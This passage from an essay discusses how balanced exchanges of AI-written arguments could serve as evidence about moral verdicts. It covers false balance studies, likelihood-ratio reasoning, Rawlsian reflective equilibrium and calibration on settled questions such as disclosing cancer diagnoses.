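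Nobody seems to have repeated these exact studies, but Han, Snook and Day (2024), in *Not every story has two sides*, used a similar design with 254 people and a question about police interrogation. Reading two opposing arguments lowered people's estimates of how much experts agreed, especially when the experts did agree. In *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, Han, Snook and Day (2026) told 307 people that nearly 90 percent of experts consider body language an unreliable sign of lying. Balanced comments still lowered people's estimates of expert agreement and their support for policies based on it. Warning people about "fake debates" had little effect.

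Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020) found that a warning did help. In *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, they showed 887 people a mock television discussion about vaccination against an invented disease. People who had read an explanation of false balance beforehand lost less of their support for vaccination. Having five advocates of the scientific position face one denier, instead of three facing three, made no detectable difference. The result on warnings may differ from Han and colleagues' because Schmid and colleagues measured people's own attitudes towards a vaccine, while Han and colleagues asked about expert consensus and policy. Northwestern University (2022) reports that, in experiments by Imundo and Rapp, reminding readers of the scientific consensus reduced the weight they gave to climate change deniers.

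None of these studies involved moral questions, and Koehler mainly studied what people thought the experts believed. But a hypothetical example shows the danger for a moral study. Suppose that before reading anything, 95 percent of people endorse the sound verdict on questions like whether a judge may take a bribe, and 5 percent endorse the unsound one. An endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 19. If reading two polished arguments changes those figures to 85 and 15 percent, the ratio falls to about 5.7. Most people would still give the right answer, but each answer would be weaker evidence of which verdict is sound.

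Pairing is therefore best kept for questions on which people already disagree. On other questions, the researcher can at least explain, after participants give their final answers, that she gave the sides equal space by design, and describe how informed people divide. If she described that division earlier, participants might copy the majority, and their endorsements would no longer be independent evidence.

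### Appealing errors and missing reasons

Sometimes the sounder verdict loses, as in the incinerator example, where only 35 percent of the townspeople sided with the valley.

Comparing likelihoods can be more informative here than counting heads. Under the model used for that example, only 20 percent of townspeople would have sided with the valley if its case had been worse than the town's by the same margin. A townsperson is therefore about 1.8 times as likely to side with the valley when the valley is right, so her siding with it raises the probability that it is right from 50 to 64 percent. An endorsement of the incinerator raises the probability that it is right only from 50 to 55 percent, since 80 percent would endorse it if it were right and 65 percent if it were wrong. The minority's answers are better evidence because these people answered against their own interests.

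This works only if someone knows how strong the bias is. If a verdict gets 35 percent support, a researcher can't tell whether the argument was good and the bias strong, or the argument bad and the bias weak. She could estimate the bias by reversing who breathes the smoke, as suggested earlier. Without that estimate, a surviving endorsement could even count against a verdict. If the convenient answer is usually wrong, readers might endorse 40 percent of sound verdicts and 50 percent of unsound ones. A surviving endorsement would then lower the probability that a verdict is sound from 50 to 44 percent.

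Both advocates are also AI systems, so their arguments determine what readers get to consider. The human defenders who check the cases may not think far beyond what a model has written.

The researcher can look for missing reasons by asking a separate group, who have read no AI text, to list everything that matters to the decision. She then gives new readers the exchange plus the most common reason that both advocates left out. If endorsement of the sale falls from 47 to 46 percent, the omission hardly mattered, but if it falls to 30 percent, many endorsements had survived only because the exchange lacked that reason. This test can't find a reason missing from both the AI arguments and the group's lists, and people probably made some of the largest moral mistakes in history because a reason didn't occur to them.

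### What "sound" could mean

The calculations treat a verdict as sound or unsound without a definition of either term, and philosophers disagree about what makes a verdict sound. A moral realist believes that moral claims are true or false regardless of what anyone thinks of them. On this view, if the seller has to keep the promise, he has to keep it even if every careful person who considers the matter disagrees.

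For a realist, Ruth's surviving endorsement is useful evidence if something makes it depend on what is morally true. The realist can point out that argument exposes factual mistakes and inconsistencies, which true moral beliefs should suffer from less often than false ones. But the realist has no better measure of moral truth to check endorsements against, so an error that everybody makes consistently could go unnoticed for centuries.

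Other philosophers identify moral correctness with what people would accept on reflection, if they had full information, enough time and no distorting bias. On that view, there is no moral fact separate from the outcome of that reflection. Ruth's answer is a very early result of the process that would determine what is correct if it were carried through to the end. She has read a page or so, and she might think differently after a month.

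This gives the reflection theorist a test that the realist lacks. Suppose 200 people read the two laptop cases and answer, then spend several months discussing promises, reading about them and considering other cases. At the end, 100 people endorse the sale, 55 of whom had endorsed it straight after the exchange. The other 100 reject it, though 35 of them had endorsed it straight after the exchange. A quick endorsement is then evidence of a considered one, with a likelihood ratio of 0.55/0.35, or about 1.6. We can calculate this ratio without knowing which verdict is right. The realist can accept these data too, but she needs a further reason to think the considered answers are true.

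The reflection theorist has difficulties too. She has to say whose reflection counts. If the correct verdict for Ruth is the one Ruth would accept after reflection, ten strangers' endorsements matter only to the extent that the strangers resemble her. If it is the one everybody would accept, and people still disagree after years of thought, there may be no correct verdict. She also has to describe good reflection without assuming which verdict it should reach. It seems fair to fault the townspeople's reflection because they stood to gain, but not because they chose the incinerator.

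### Rawls and the other possible views

John Rawls gave the best-known account of moral reflection in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person starts with her considered judgments, those she makes confidently, calmly and with nothing to gain from either answer, and looks for principles that explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, she revises one or the other, and she repeats this until her principles and judgments fit. Rawls called the result reflective equilibrium.

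The earlier comparison between the seller and the landlord could be one step in this process. If Ruth endorses the sale but thinks the landlord is bound, she might adopt the principle that a promise binds more tightly when someone's home depends on it. That principle fits both judgments, but she still has to test it against the next case.

Rawls distinguished two ways of doing this. A person might consider only principles that roughly match what she already believes, and tidy up the discrepancies. Or she might consider every view she could plausibly come to hold, together with the arguments for each. He thought moral philosophy was concerned with the second, which later writers call wide reflective equilibrium. This process may change her views radically, because she has to take rival views seriously rather than merely defend her own. He doubted that anyone could fully reach this state, but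 thought it worth approaching.

A balanced exchange is a small step toward reflective equilibrium. It presents one rival view on one question, argued by an advocate, and requires Ruth to answer yes or no, whereas Rawls would have her revise her principles. Her surviving endorsement has passed one test that a considered judgment should pass, but she hasn't reached equilibrium and might still change her mind if someone mentions the landlord.

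Researchers could bring the exchange closer to Rawls's method with little extra work. After Ruth's final answer, they could ask for her main reason and then give her three or four other cases where that reason applies. If her answers fit the reason, her endorsement belongs to a wider pattern in her judgments. If they don't, she should have a chance to change any of her answers, including her verdict on the laptop. Researchers could also follow Rawls in setting aside judgments from people with something to gain, which would exclude the whole town from judging the incinerator.

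Critics of reflective equilibrium object that a person could make a set of prejudices perfectly coherent. Having to answer more rival views makes this harder, but not impossible. Rawls set aside whether the principles people reach through reflection are true, so a realist will want other evidence that reflection leads to the truth.

### Testing the method on settled questions

One way to get such evidence is to run the procedure on moral questions that people now regard as settled and see how often it yields the accepted verdict. This would be a calibration test, like checking a thermometer in boiling water before measuring an unknown temperature.

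The best questions would be ones that specialists consider settled but other people find difficult. Slavery would be a poor choice because almost everyone today already rejects it, so neither a single argument nor an exchange could change the result much. A better choice would be whether doctors should tell patients that they have cancer. Around 1960, surveys found that most American doctors preferred not to. By the late 1970s nearly all preferred to, and American medical ethics now treats a competent patient's right to know as settled. Readers who have never thought about the question may well be drawn to the older view that a kind doctor spares a frightened patient the news.

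For each question, a model argues for the accepted verdict and for its opposite, and the researcher uses the same four groups as in the laptop study. Suppose that 70 percent of those who read only the case for the accepted verdict endorse it, and 60 percent of those who read only the case for the rejected verdict endorse that one. Among readers of both cases, 55 percent endorse the accepted verdict, 35 percent endorse the rejected one, and 10 percent endorse neither. These percentages would be measurements of the likelihoods from the start of this section. Endorsement is 20 points higher for sound verdicts than for unsound ones among readers of both cases, and 10 points higher among readers of a single case.

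The group that reads nothing is essential as a baseline. If 65 percent of them endorse the accepted verdict and 25 percent the rejected one, people judged better without reading any argument, as happened with common-sense questions in Palta and colleagues' experiment. In that case, the exchange would have produced better judgments than the single argument only because it harmed people's judgment less.

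People who read the same texts are exposed to the same flaws in them, so the precision of this test depends mainly on the number of questions. Suppose the exchange has an average advantage of 10 points over single arguments, with a standard deviation of 30 points across questions. With 40 questions, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 1 to 19 points, however many people read each text. Roughly 70 questions are needed for an 80 percent chance of detecting the advantage, and it may be hard to find that many that are both settled and difficult.

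The models arguing each side could also bias the test. Current models learned the accepted answers in training, and they may hedge or argue weakly when told to defend hiding a diagnosis. The accepted verdict would then win because its side was argued more forcefully, and that advantage would disappear on a question where the model had learned no accepted answer. The researcher should score both texts for hedging and have skilled human debaters write some of the cases for the rejected side. If the separation shrinks from 20 points to 5 when humans write those cases, most of it came from the models' weak arguments for that side.

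Even a clean result might not apply to disputed questions. People may have settled the question about cancer patients because one side had a much better case, and may still disagree about the laptop because the cases are close. On close questions, readers might endorse 47 percent of sound verdicts and 43 percent of unsound ones. Ruth's surviving endorsement would then raise the probability that the verdict is sound from 50 percent to only 52 percent, but a researcher using the calibrated figures would report 61 percent.

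A moral question may also seem settled only because one side won. A researcher listing settled moral verdicts in 1900 might have included the view that women should not vote. If balanced exchanges had led readers to reject that view, she would have counted this as a failure of the method. A list made today could contain similar mistakes, most likely about people or animals who have no say in what counts as settled, and a procedure that reproduced our prejudices would score well on it.

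Grouping the questions by how recently people settled them would help with the first problem but not the second. If the separation is 25 points for questions settled a century ago and 8 points for those settled within the last generation, the researcher should expect fewer than 8 points for the laptop question, which nobody has settled yet.
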